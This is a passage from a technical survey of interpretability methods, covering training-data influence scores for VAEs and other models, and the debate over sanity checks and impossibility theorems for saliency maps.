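$$\text{VAE-TracIn}(x^n, x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left[\bar U_c(x^n) \cdot \bar U_c(x) + \bar V_c(x^n) \cdot \bar V_c(x)\right].$$

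The step size has dropped out, which leaves the ranking unchanged as long as it is the same at every checkpoint.

Kong and Chaudhuri also prove that, with high probability, averaging over enough draws brings an estimate of the leave-one-out influence as close as one likes to its true value. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many draws. The theorem covers the error from random draws when two models have already been trained, one with $x^n$ and one without. It does not guarantee that gradient products match the result of retraining.

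Most of the experiments used 16 draws and 30 evenly spaced checkpoints from 1.5 million training steps, with 64 images per step. On MNIST, training therefore went through the whole dataset about 53 times between consecutive checkpoints, while Pruthi and colleagues' derivation assumes a single pass.

### Scoring the encoder alone

The score has a part for the decoder and a part for the encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar keep only the encoder part, because they want to explain encoders that people will use without their decoders. They compute the same loss as before but differentiate it only with respect to the encoder's weights. This method works for any autoencoder, with either influence functions or TracIn. The decoder still affects the score, because the loss depends on the image it rebuilds. The score therefore estimates how much $x^n$ helps $x$ through changes to the encoder, with the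 decoder held fixed.

This method doesn't fit contrastive training because the loss compares pictures with one another, so the gradient for one picture depends on the others in the batch. Averaging over many random batches would give each picture a stable gradient, but it would miss the picture's effect on training as a contrast for other pictures.

### An image's influence on itself

Most training images should have a large influence on their own reconstruction. Kong and Chaudhuri therefore checked how often a training image came first in its own ranking, using the first 128 images of each training set. On MNIST, 99.2% of the images did so with 64 latent units, and all of them did with 128 units. On CIFAR-10, only 60.9% and 60.2% did. When they trained a separate VAE on each CIFAR-10 class, the average rose to 99.8%. They suspect the VAE for the full dataset fits it poorly, although each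 single-class ranking also has only 5,000 candidates instead of 50,000.

Apart from noise in the draws, an image's score with itself is the squared length of its gradient, so another image can score higher only if its gradient is longer. The CIFAR-10 result therefore suggests that, for about 40% of the images, another image with a longer gradient scored higher.

A harder test used blends of two MNIST digits, 75% of one and 25% of the other, for which both original digits should rank high. With 128 latent units, VAE-TracIn ranked the main digit first for 46.7% of the 90 blends. A nearest-neighbour search in another autoencoder's latent space did so for 63.3%. VAE-TracIn ranked the faint digit higher, with a median rank of 6,043 compared with 13,405 for nearest neighbours, but a user reading the top of the list would still almost never see it.

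### Proponents and opponents among the digits

For each MNIST test image, Kong and Chaudhuri examined the 60 training images (0.1%) with the highest influence scores and the 60 with the lowest. About 82% of the strongest proponents and about 40% of the strongest opponents belonged to the test image's class. A random selection would give about 10%.

The strongest opponents of a handwritten two were often other twos with a different thickness or style. In a classifier, an opponent is often a similar picture with a different label, but a VAE has no labels. Strong opponents were also closer than average to the test image in the latent space. With 64 latent units, the average distance from the test image was 0.94 for strong proponents, 1.78 for strong opponents and 2.54 for all training images. As in the Gaussian mixture, images of the same kind compete over the same weights, while very different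 images have little effect either way. For ones, threes, fives and eights, however, the strongest opponents seemed about as likely to come from another class as from the same one.

These results also show a weakness in the class-match check from the previous section. Under that check, a good ranking should have few matches at the bottom. But the bottom of an influence ranking holds the strongest opponents, and a correct list of those can be full of matches.

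### Why bright images dominate on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the strongest proponents tended to have the same colours as the test image but brighter, and many had high contrast. Their latent representations were also farther from the origin, at an average distance of 7.42, compared with 5.06 for all training images and 3.89 for strong opponents.

The product of two gradients grows with their lengths as well as with their agreement. Suppose the network has two weights, the test gradient is (1, 0.2), and there are two training images:

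| Training gradient | Length | Product with test gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 12 | 0.83 |

The first gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the test gradient, but the second scores twelve times as high because it is so long. With a test gradient of (1, −0.5), the second would still score five times as high as the first, even though its cosine with the test gradient is only 0.32. A few images with very long gradients can therefore rank near the top for many unrelated test images.

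Bright and high-contrast pictures are likely to have large gradients. The gradient of the squared reconstruction error grows in proportion to the pixel errors. A VAE that fits CIFAR-10 poorly produces blurry pictures without extreme values, which leaves large errors in very bright or very dark areas. One training step on a bright blue picture then shifts the decoder strongly towards blue, which lowers the loss on every test image with a blue background. This would explain the matching but brighter colours.

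Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the bright picture changed the weights more than any other, its high score accurately describes training. But a user who wants to know what is specific to this test image learns little from a picture that ranks near the top for every test image.

### Which similarity measures pass basic tests

Ranking by the cosine instead removes the advantage of long gradients. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared this measure with 13 others on classifiers of images, text and tables. In their random-weights test, the ranking from a trained network must differ from the ranking from an untrained one. The class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the model predicts for the test example. For the subclass test, they sorted the original classes at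 random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class. The average success rates for seven of the measures were as follows:

| Measure | Random-weights test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
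| Influence function, cosine form | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Inner product in the last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |

Hanawa and colleagues traced the low scores of the gradient product and the influence function to gradient length. On CIFAR-10, these measures repeatedly selected the same few training images with extremely long gradients, whatever the class of the test image.

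The gradient cosine's class score is nearly perfect partly because the measure uses the training labels. For a linear classifier, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors, where each error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The second factor is never negative for two examples with the same label, but it can be for examples with different labels, which helps the measure find examples of the same class. A VAE has no labels, so nobody should expect a score of 0.996 there. The subclass test is fairer, since the errors alone did no better than chance on it. But distance between raw inputs, which ignores the model, scored 0.644 on that test and beat all but two of the measures in the table.

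Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, differentiate the gradient cosine with respect to the training image's pixels to map the regions that make that image influential. To test the maps, they kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a CIFAR-10 training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. When they kept 70% of the pixels, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

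They also added a red square to the training pictures of sheep in a sheep-or-cow task. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. An ordinary saliency map of one such test picture highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight, but the map of the most influential training image highlighted the square. These experiments used classifiers, but the method needs only a loss for each image, which a VAE also has.

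### Self-influence and data cleaning

A training image's *self-influence* is its influence score with itself. Kong and Chaudhuri found that VAE training images with high self-influence had large losses and were hard to recognise or high in contrast, while those with low self-influence shared simple shapes or backgrounds. The kernel density estimator gives the same result because every bump has the same height at its own centre, so deleting an image matters most where few others are nearby.

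This suggests a way to clean a dataset without labels, by sorting it by self-influence and having a person inspect the top. To test this, they added 1,000 images to MNIST from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, and 1,000 celebrity photographs to CIFAR-10. They plotted the share of foreign images found against the share of the list checked, and measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). A random order gives about 0.5 and a near-perfect one about 1. The AUC was 0.887 for MNIST and 0.760 for CIFAR-10 with 128 latent units, and slightly lower with 64. An AUC of 0.760 means that a foreign photograph ranked above a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture about three times in four. That would save an inspector some work, but it is far from good enough for automatic deletion. Sorting by loss alone would be a sensible comparison, since loss is closely related to self-influence and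 takes less computation.

They then deleted the images with the highest self-influence from the mixed MNIST set and retrained. The average test loss fell from 0.00424 to 0.00418 after they removed 8 images. It moved up and down as they removed more, reaching 0.00421 at 64 images and returning to 0.00418 at 1,024. A drop of about 1.4% that doesn't grow with the number of deletions is weak evidence that these images were harming the model. Deleting random images, and retraining several times on the same data, would show how much of the drop is noise.

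The case for this use is stronger with classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images a wrong label, and TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its self-influence ranking. Two other methods, including influence functions, placed fewer than half of them there. However, unlike a wrong label, which is definitely an error, an unusual image in an unlabelled collection may be valuable for training.

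### Agreement with real retraining

None of these results shows that a high score predicts the effect of removing the image from the training set. For single-class CIFAR-10 VAEs, Kong and Chaudhuri compared their scores with the changes in test loss over the first 1,000 training steps. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.93 for nine classes and 0.61 for the tenth. This supports the gradient approximation for individual steps, but they saved a checkpoint at every step for this test and did not compare the scores with retrained models.

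Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, did retrain. They define how strongly a VAE memorises an image as

$$M(x^n) = \log P(x^n \mid \text{all images}) - \log P(x^n \mid \text{all images except } x^n),$$

where $P$ averages over training runs with different random choices. This is self-influence with the negative log probability as the loss. To make it affordable, they divided the training set into ten parts, trained a VAE on each combination of nine, and repeated this ten times with new divisions. Every image was absent from ten of the hundred models and present in the other ninety, so they could compare the two groups.

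On CIFAR-10, some of the most memorised pictures looked odd, but others looked as ordinary as the least memorised ones. One MNIST digit was an extreme outlier when it was left out of the training set, with a log probability of about −178, but about average for its class when it was included, at −97. More than half of the 5% most memorised celebrity photographs had an unremarkable probability after training. Memorisation also did not correlate strongly with a common test for it based on pixel-level nearest neighbours.

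Kong and Chaudhuri describe their results as consistent with these, and in both, improbable images are more likely to have a high score. But a method that uses only the finished model could miss an image that the model had memorised completely. Kong and Chaudhuri computed self-influence only at the final checkpoint. The MNIST digit's loss was ordinary once the VAE had trained on it, so its gradient at that checkpoint may have been ordinary too. Comparing the two scores image by image would show how often this happens.

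Studies of classifiers give further reason for caution. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that, in tests on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, the accuracy of influence functions depended strongly on the network's depth, width and regularisation (penalties that restrain its weights). *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), by Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, re-examines those experiments and questions the procedures used to validate the estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) accepts that the estimates often fail to match leave-one-out retraining. It proposes comparing them instead with how the trained network would change if an example were removed but the network's weights and outputs had to stay close to their current values.

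Retraining is a noisy standard because two runs on identical data produce different networks. The initial weights and the order of the images are random, and the resulting difference can easily be larger than the effect of one image. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore propose predicting how the distribution of outputs over many runs depends on the data. They also show that influence functions arise naturally in this setting without assuming a convex loss. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that leave-one-out effects tend to miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

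Deleting a large group and retraining gives a clearer signal. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, did this for a model that generates pictures from captions, trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the training images that a given method ranked highest, trained a new model and measured how much the loss on the generated picture rose. The increases are in thousandths:

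| Ranking method | Time per picture | 500 images removed | 4,000 images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Raw pixels | 0.6 seconds | 3.59 | 3.98 |
| DINO, a self-supervised encoder | 12 milliseconds | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| D-TRAK, based on gradients | 47 seconds | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning | 2.28 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| Fast method | 19 milliseconds | 5.28 | 9.35 |

Removing 4,000 random images did no more damage than removing 500, so most of that increase probably comes from retraining itself. Closeness in DINO's representation predicted the effect of deletion far better than closeness in pixels, but the slower influence methods did better still. The slowest method reverses the usual test by adjusting the model to forget the generated picture, then checking which training images the model reconstructs worse than before.

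Wang and colleagues used 50 million scores from this unlearning method to train a small network on top of DINO and CLIP's text encoder. The network places images with high scores close to the generated picture in a latent space, so a nearest-neighbour search can find them. This keeps most of the unlearning method's accuracy and runs about 400,000 times as fast. However, it only ranks the images and doesn't estimate how much influence each one had, and it repeats any mistakes the unlearning method makes. Retraining Stable Diffusion, a much larger model, would have taken too much computation, so they could check its fast rankings only against those of the unlearning method.

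## Whether saliency maps depend on what a classifier learned

Saliency maps are meant to show which part of a test photograph a classifier's answer depends on, whereas influence scores can trace the answer back to training images. Several popular saliency methods draw crisp, convincing-looking outlines of the bird or digit in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some of these outlines barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Researchers still disagree about what this implies for the methods.

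### Computing a map

Let $S(x)$ be the classifier's score for one class, such as "horse", before the softmax step. The *plain gradient* gives pixel $i$ the value

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the class score changes as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. If the value is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.02. *Backpropagation* computes these values for every pixel in a single pass that works backwards from the output, layer by layer. The maps tend to look noisy.

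*Guided backpropagation* changes one step of that pass. Most image networks contain *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit was off when the network processed the picture, the ordinary backward pass blocks the signal there, because a tiny change in the picture can't affect the output through that unit. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal:

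$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}\left[f^{l} > 0\right] \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[R^{l+1} > 0\right] \cdot R^{l+1}.$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's output, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above, and $R^l$ is the signal the unit passes on. The values at the pixels are no longer the gradient of the class score, but the picture is much cleaner.

*Grad-CAM* works at a coarser scale. A *convolutional* layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, its *feature map*, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over its grid, and adds them up:

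$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The result is a blurry patch, which a program enlarges to the size of the photograph. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

Gradients can miss pixels that matter. Suppose a picture has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.6, and the class score is their sum but never more than 1. The sum is 1.4, well over the ceiling, so small changes have no effect and both gradients are zero. Yet turning both pixels black would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by starting from a *baseline* picture $\bar{x}$, usually black, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to the photograph:

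$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\left(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\right) dt.$$

In the example, the class score rises along the first 71% of the line and then stays flat, so the two pixels get 0.57 and 0.43. A related method, *gradient × input*, takes less compute because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value and needs no integral, but here it would still give zero.

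SHAP-type scores approximate the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine switching the pixels from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and recording how much each switch changes the output. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|!\,(d - |A| - 1)!}{d!}\left[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\right],$$

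where $d$ is the number of pixels and $v(A)$ is the output when only the pixels in the set $A$ have their actual values. In the two-pixel example, the brighter pixel adds 0.8 if it goes first and 0.4 if it goes second, so it gets 0.6. The other gets 0.4. A photograph has far too many orders to try them all, so programs sample some of them or treat whole patches as single players.

### Linearity and completeness

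Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divided the score differently, but both pairs of numbers add up to 1, the difference between the class score for the picture and for the black baseline. A method with this property is *complete*:

$$\sum_i E_i(x) = S(x) - S(\bar{x}),$$

where $E_i$ is the score the method gives to pixel $i$. Integrated Gradients is complete because it adds up the rate of change of $S$ along the line, and that sum is the total change. Shapley values are complete because the steps in any order lead from the baseline to the picture. The plain gradient is not complete, since its two zeros leave the whole difference unexplained.

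A method is *linear* if the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps:

$$E(aS_1 + bS_2) = a\,E(S_1) + b\,E(S_2).$$

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all have this property, which also makes it possible to combine the maps for an encoder's many outputs. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are neither linear nor complete. Both discard negative values, so the map for a score and the map for its negative don't sum to zero.

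### Replacing the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the random-weights test on saliency maps in two versions. In the *cascading* version, they reset the output layer, then the layer below it, and so on down to the first layer, computing a new map at each stage. In the other version, they reset one layer at a time and kept the others unchanged.

The largest of their main models was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they reset in 17 stages. They also trained a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions, each on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST these two networks classified 99.2% and 98.7% of the test digits correctly, so both had learned something that resetting could remove.

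To measure how far the maps changed, Adebayo and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores before and after, once with the scores' plus and minus signs and once without them. On ImageNet they added two measures meant for natural pictures. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the other compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. They also compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. A value well above zero therefore means that two maps have something in common.

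Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomisation went on, so these methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed on any network or dataset, even when no trained weights were left. One network had been trained on X-rays from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps of the same X-ray for this network and for a copy with completely random weights.

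Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after many stages of randomisation, and the measures that ignore the scores' signs stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Roughly the same pixels kept the large scores, while whether they counted for or against the class became arbitrary.

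The label test trains networks on labels that have no relation to the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a three might be labelled "seven", and trained the networks until they had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training pictures. Such networks can only guess the labels of new pictures. Their maps from plain gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture, differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The digit also remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily take it for a sensible explanation, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

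### Outlines without training

Adebayo and colleagues noticed how much some of the maps resemble the output of an *edge detector*, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model at all. A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the picture, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

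$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{p-q},$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3-by-3 block of positions centred on $p$, $a_q$ is 1 if the unit at position $q$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $w_{p-q}$ is the weight that this unit's filter gives to pixel $p$. Inside a patch of even colour, the units around a pixel are either all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge some are on and some are off, and the value is different.

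A gradient map can mark an edge even when the filter was never trained. For example, a row of pixels might have the brightnesses 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, and an untrained filter the arbitrary weights 1, −3, 1. Where the brightness is constant, the filter gives −1 or −3, and the ReLU turns both into zero. Only the unit centred on the last 1 is on, because 1 − 3 + 3 is positive. The gradient map for the row is therefore 0, 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge.

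In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient mixes positive and negative signals from many paths, which probably obscures much of the outline. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signals at every layer, so they can't cancel the positive ones. Earlier theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that guided backpropagation seems to recover part of the input image.

The outlines in Integrated Gradients have a simpler source. With a black baseline, the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's own value. The background in MNIST is exactly zero, so its scores are zero whatever the weights are, and any non-zero scores lie on the digit. Random weights make those scores random, but a viewer still sees a digit. This explains why the measures that ignore sign stayed high while the signed correlation collapsed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022),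 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, made this point in reply to the test, noting that their method passes when the scores keep their signs. This is a fair defence of the signed scores, but it does not extend to heat maps that show only the size of each score.

### Confounding by the task

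On MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so even an untrained network responds mostly to it. A trained network ought to depend on the digit too, so a good map of it highlights the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the two maps can therefore look alike without any fault in the method. ImageNet has a milder version of the problem, because many of its photographs show one centred object. In causal inference terms, the task is a *confounder* because it determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the researchers test it on.

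To remedy this, Yona and Greenfeld invented tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For the same intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

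They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. The fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of the same network before fine-tuning covered both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well.

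These experiments refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They rely on example pictures rather than similarity scores over a whole test set, but a few clear counterexamples are enough. The criticism of the method still holds for ordinary photographs. If the trained and random networks give the same map of a bone X-ray, the map may well be correct, but a doctor can't use it to find out what the network learned in training. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. They worry that almost every method may pass a carefully designed test, in which case passing would mean very little.

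### Noise and leftover structure

Binder and colleagues started from the finding that saliency methods rank in roughly the reverse order in the randomisation test and in a test that blurs parts of the picture. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. LRP divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels.

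Part of the explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The maps before and after randomisation then count as completely different, which is the best possible result. In deep ReLU networks, gradients behave much like noise, so the plain gradient has an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

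Resetting the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave that patch dark before and after the reset. Binder and colleagues kept the layers up to the twelfth in VGG-16, another ImageNet network, and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted a fish's outline and a golf flagstick, while the grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.

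Strong signals also tend to survive passing through random layers. Suppose a random unit takes its input from two equally large groups of units, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer therefore usually remain important to the random layers that follow.

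ResNets preserve even more, because their *skip connections* carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset single layers in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. They approximate such a network as a sum $A + B$, where only $A$ contains the random weights. By linearity, the network's map is the map of $A$ plus the map of $B$, and there is no reason for the map of $B$ to change. A method could only score better on the test by adding noise or dropping a real part of the explanation.

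These arguments count strongly against ranking methods by how much their maps change. They are weaker against the original result for guided backpropagation, because its maps looked the same even when every layer was random and no trained layer was left to preserve anything.

Guided backpropagation's success in the blurring test also doesn't establish that its maps depend on what the classifier learned. Blurring an object's outlines would probably confuse any classifier, so a map that follows edges could do well without depending on the weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) offers some evidence of this for another family of methods. Maps computed from a completely random ResNet-34 were still slightly better than random noise at finding pixels whose deletion harmed the trained network, although maps from the trained network were considerably better.

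### Amended tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smoothed version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each picture before making comparisons, and it randomises the network's layers from the bottom up so that trained lower layers can't pass structure to random upper ones. With less noise in the maps, the results for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad got markedly worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while those for guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

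Their other version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the pixel scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$ from the share $p_b$ in each bin, and measures how much this rises when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random map}) - \xi(\text{original map})}{\xi(\text{original map})}.$$

The test is based on the idea that a random network should have a more disorderly map. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. However, the bins record how many pixels have each score, not where those pixels are, so the high scores could move from the horse to the sky without changing the entropy.

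Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves were. They made small changes, which should not affect a test's result, and disruptive ones, which should, and combined the outcomes into a reliability score between 0 and 1. One of the two amended tests scored highest in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, though often by very little, and no test scored above 0.74. No saliency method ranked best in every case, and a random map, included as a control, sometimes ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

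Even so, every method they examined changed to some degree when the weights were randomised. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them pass if any change is enough.

### What passing and failing imply

A map that fails the test may still be correct. On MNIST, for example, a map should highlight the digit for almost any network. A failure also applies only to the network and pictures tested, and guided backpropagation fails on one task but passes on another. It therefore makes sense to run the test on one's own model, which takes little more than computing each map twice.

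Passing the test shows only that something in the weights affects the map. A method that fed the weights into a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would get a perfect result, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, yet its maps would have no connection with which pixels matter. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a yes-or-no check but reject it as a way to choose between two methods that both pass.

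Developers can also modify a method so that it passes the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP. Much of a bird's shape disappears from the modified LRP map once the weights are randomised, and a handwritten three disappears from the modified gradient × input map when the network has been trained on randomised data. The modified maps may also be more faithful, but these results can't establish that.

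The test is still used on newer kinds of model, sometimes to draw stronger conclusions than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into patches and processes them together. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". They may be, but maps produced by a random number generator would also have changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and finds that how much the maps changed depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. Passing the test on one architecture is therefore weak evidence that a method would pass on another.

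### The impossibility theorems

None of these tests checks whether a person can use a map to predict what the model will do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a model's behaviour.

Consider a model with a single pixel, whose value is 0.5 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. Somebody wants to know whether brightening the pixel slightly will raise the class score. Here are three possible models, where $v$ is the pixel's value:

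| Class score | Integrated Gradients or SHAP | Gradient at 0.5 | Effect of brightening to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.1 |
| $1.25v$ up to 0.4, then flat at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.5v$ up to 0.4, then $1 - v$ | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the picture, so by completeness the pixel's score must be the difference, 0.5, for each. But brightening the pixel raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

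Suppose the person sees a score of 0.5 and answers "it will rise" with probability $p$, and "it will fall" otherwise. They are right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the third with probability $1 - p$. These add up to 1 whatever rule the person follows, so across the two models they do no better on average than if they tossed a coin without looking at the map.

Linearity extends the argument to pictures with many pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues need it only for models that add up a separate function $g_i$ of each pixel. In these models, each pixel's score depends only on its own function, so completeness fixes the score at $g_i(x_i) - g_i(\bar{x}_i)$. Each function can still rise or fall near $x_i$ without changing the map, provided this difference stays the same.

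The theorems also assume that the set of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that it contains functions that bend like those in the table. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since a few ReLU units can compute all three functions. The theorems apply only to questions about how the output behaves around the picture. The methods were built to answer a different question, how the total difference from the baseline divides among the pixels. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value may still give different answers to that question, as they did with 0.57 and 0.6.

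The result concerns the worst case over all the models that a network could represent, and does not imply that every map of every trained network is useless. If training favours functions that rise or fall steadily between a black image and the actual picture, a high score may often predict the effect of a small change. But a user would need evidence that the particular network behaves this way, and completeness and linearity don't provide it.

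### What escapes the theorems

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems don't cover it. It is different for each of the three models in the table, and wherever the function is smooth, it by definition gives the effect of sufficiently small changes correctly. It can be wrong about larger changes. For example, the second model has a gradient of zero at 0.5, but darkening the pixel to 0.3 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.375. The theorems don't cover guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM either, but that doesn't guarantee that those methods are reliable.

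Restricting the model also helps. If the class score is a linear function of the pixels, dividing a pixel's Integrated Gradients score by the pixel's difference from its baseline value gives the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is the same everywhere.

The most general solution is to run the model again, for example by changing the pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has stated exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly in this way can outperform many methods that are more complex. The user has to choose which changes to try, because a photograph allows too many to test them all. Changes that produce unnatural pictures also have the same problem as erasure tests.

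*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, a 2025 conference paper about the defects of SHAP-type scores, still counts them among the most widely used methods for scoring the importance of inputs. Despite the theorems, it is reasonable to use a saliency map to suggest which change to try first, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when a map led them to the source tag on the horse pictures.

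## Saliency maps for encoders without labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain an encoder that has no named outputs by combining its whole representation into a single number, so each photograph gets one saliency map instead of one for each latent unit.

### One number from a whole representation

Let $x$ be the photograph and $\tilde{x}$ a copy of it whose pixels can vary. Crabbé and van der Schaar take the inner product of the two representations:

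$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x}).$$

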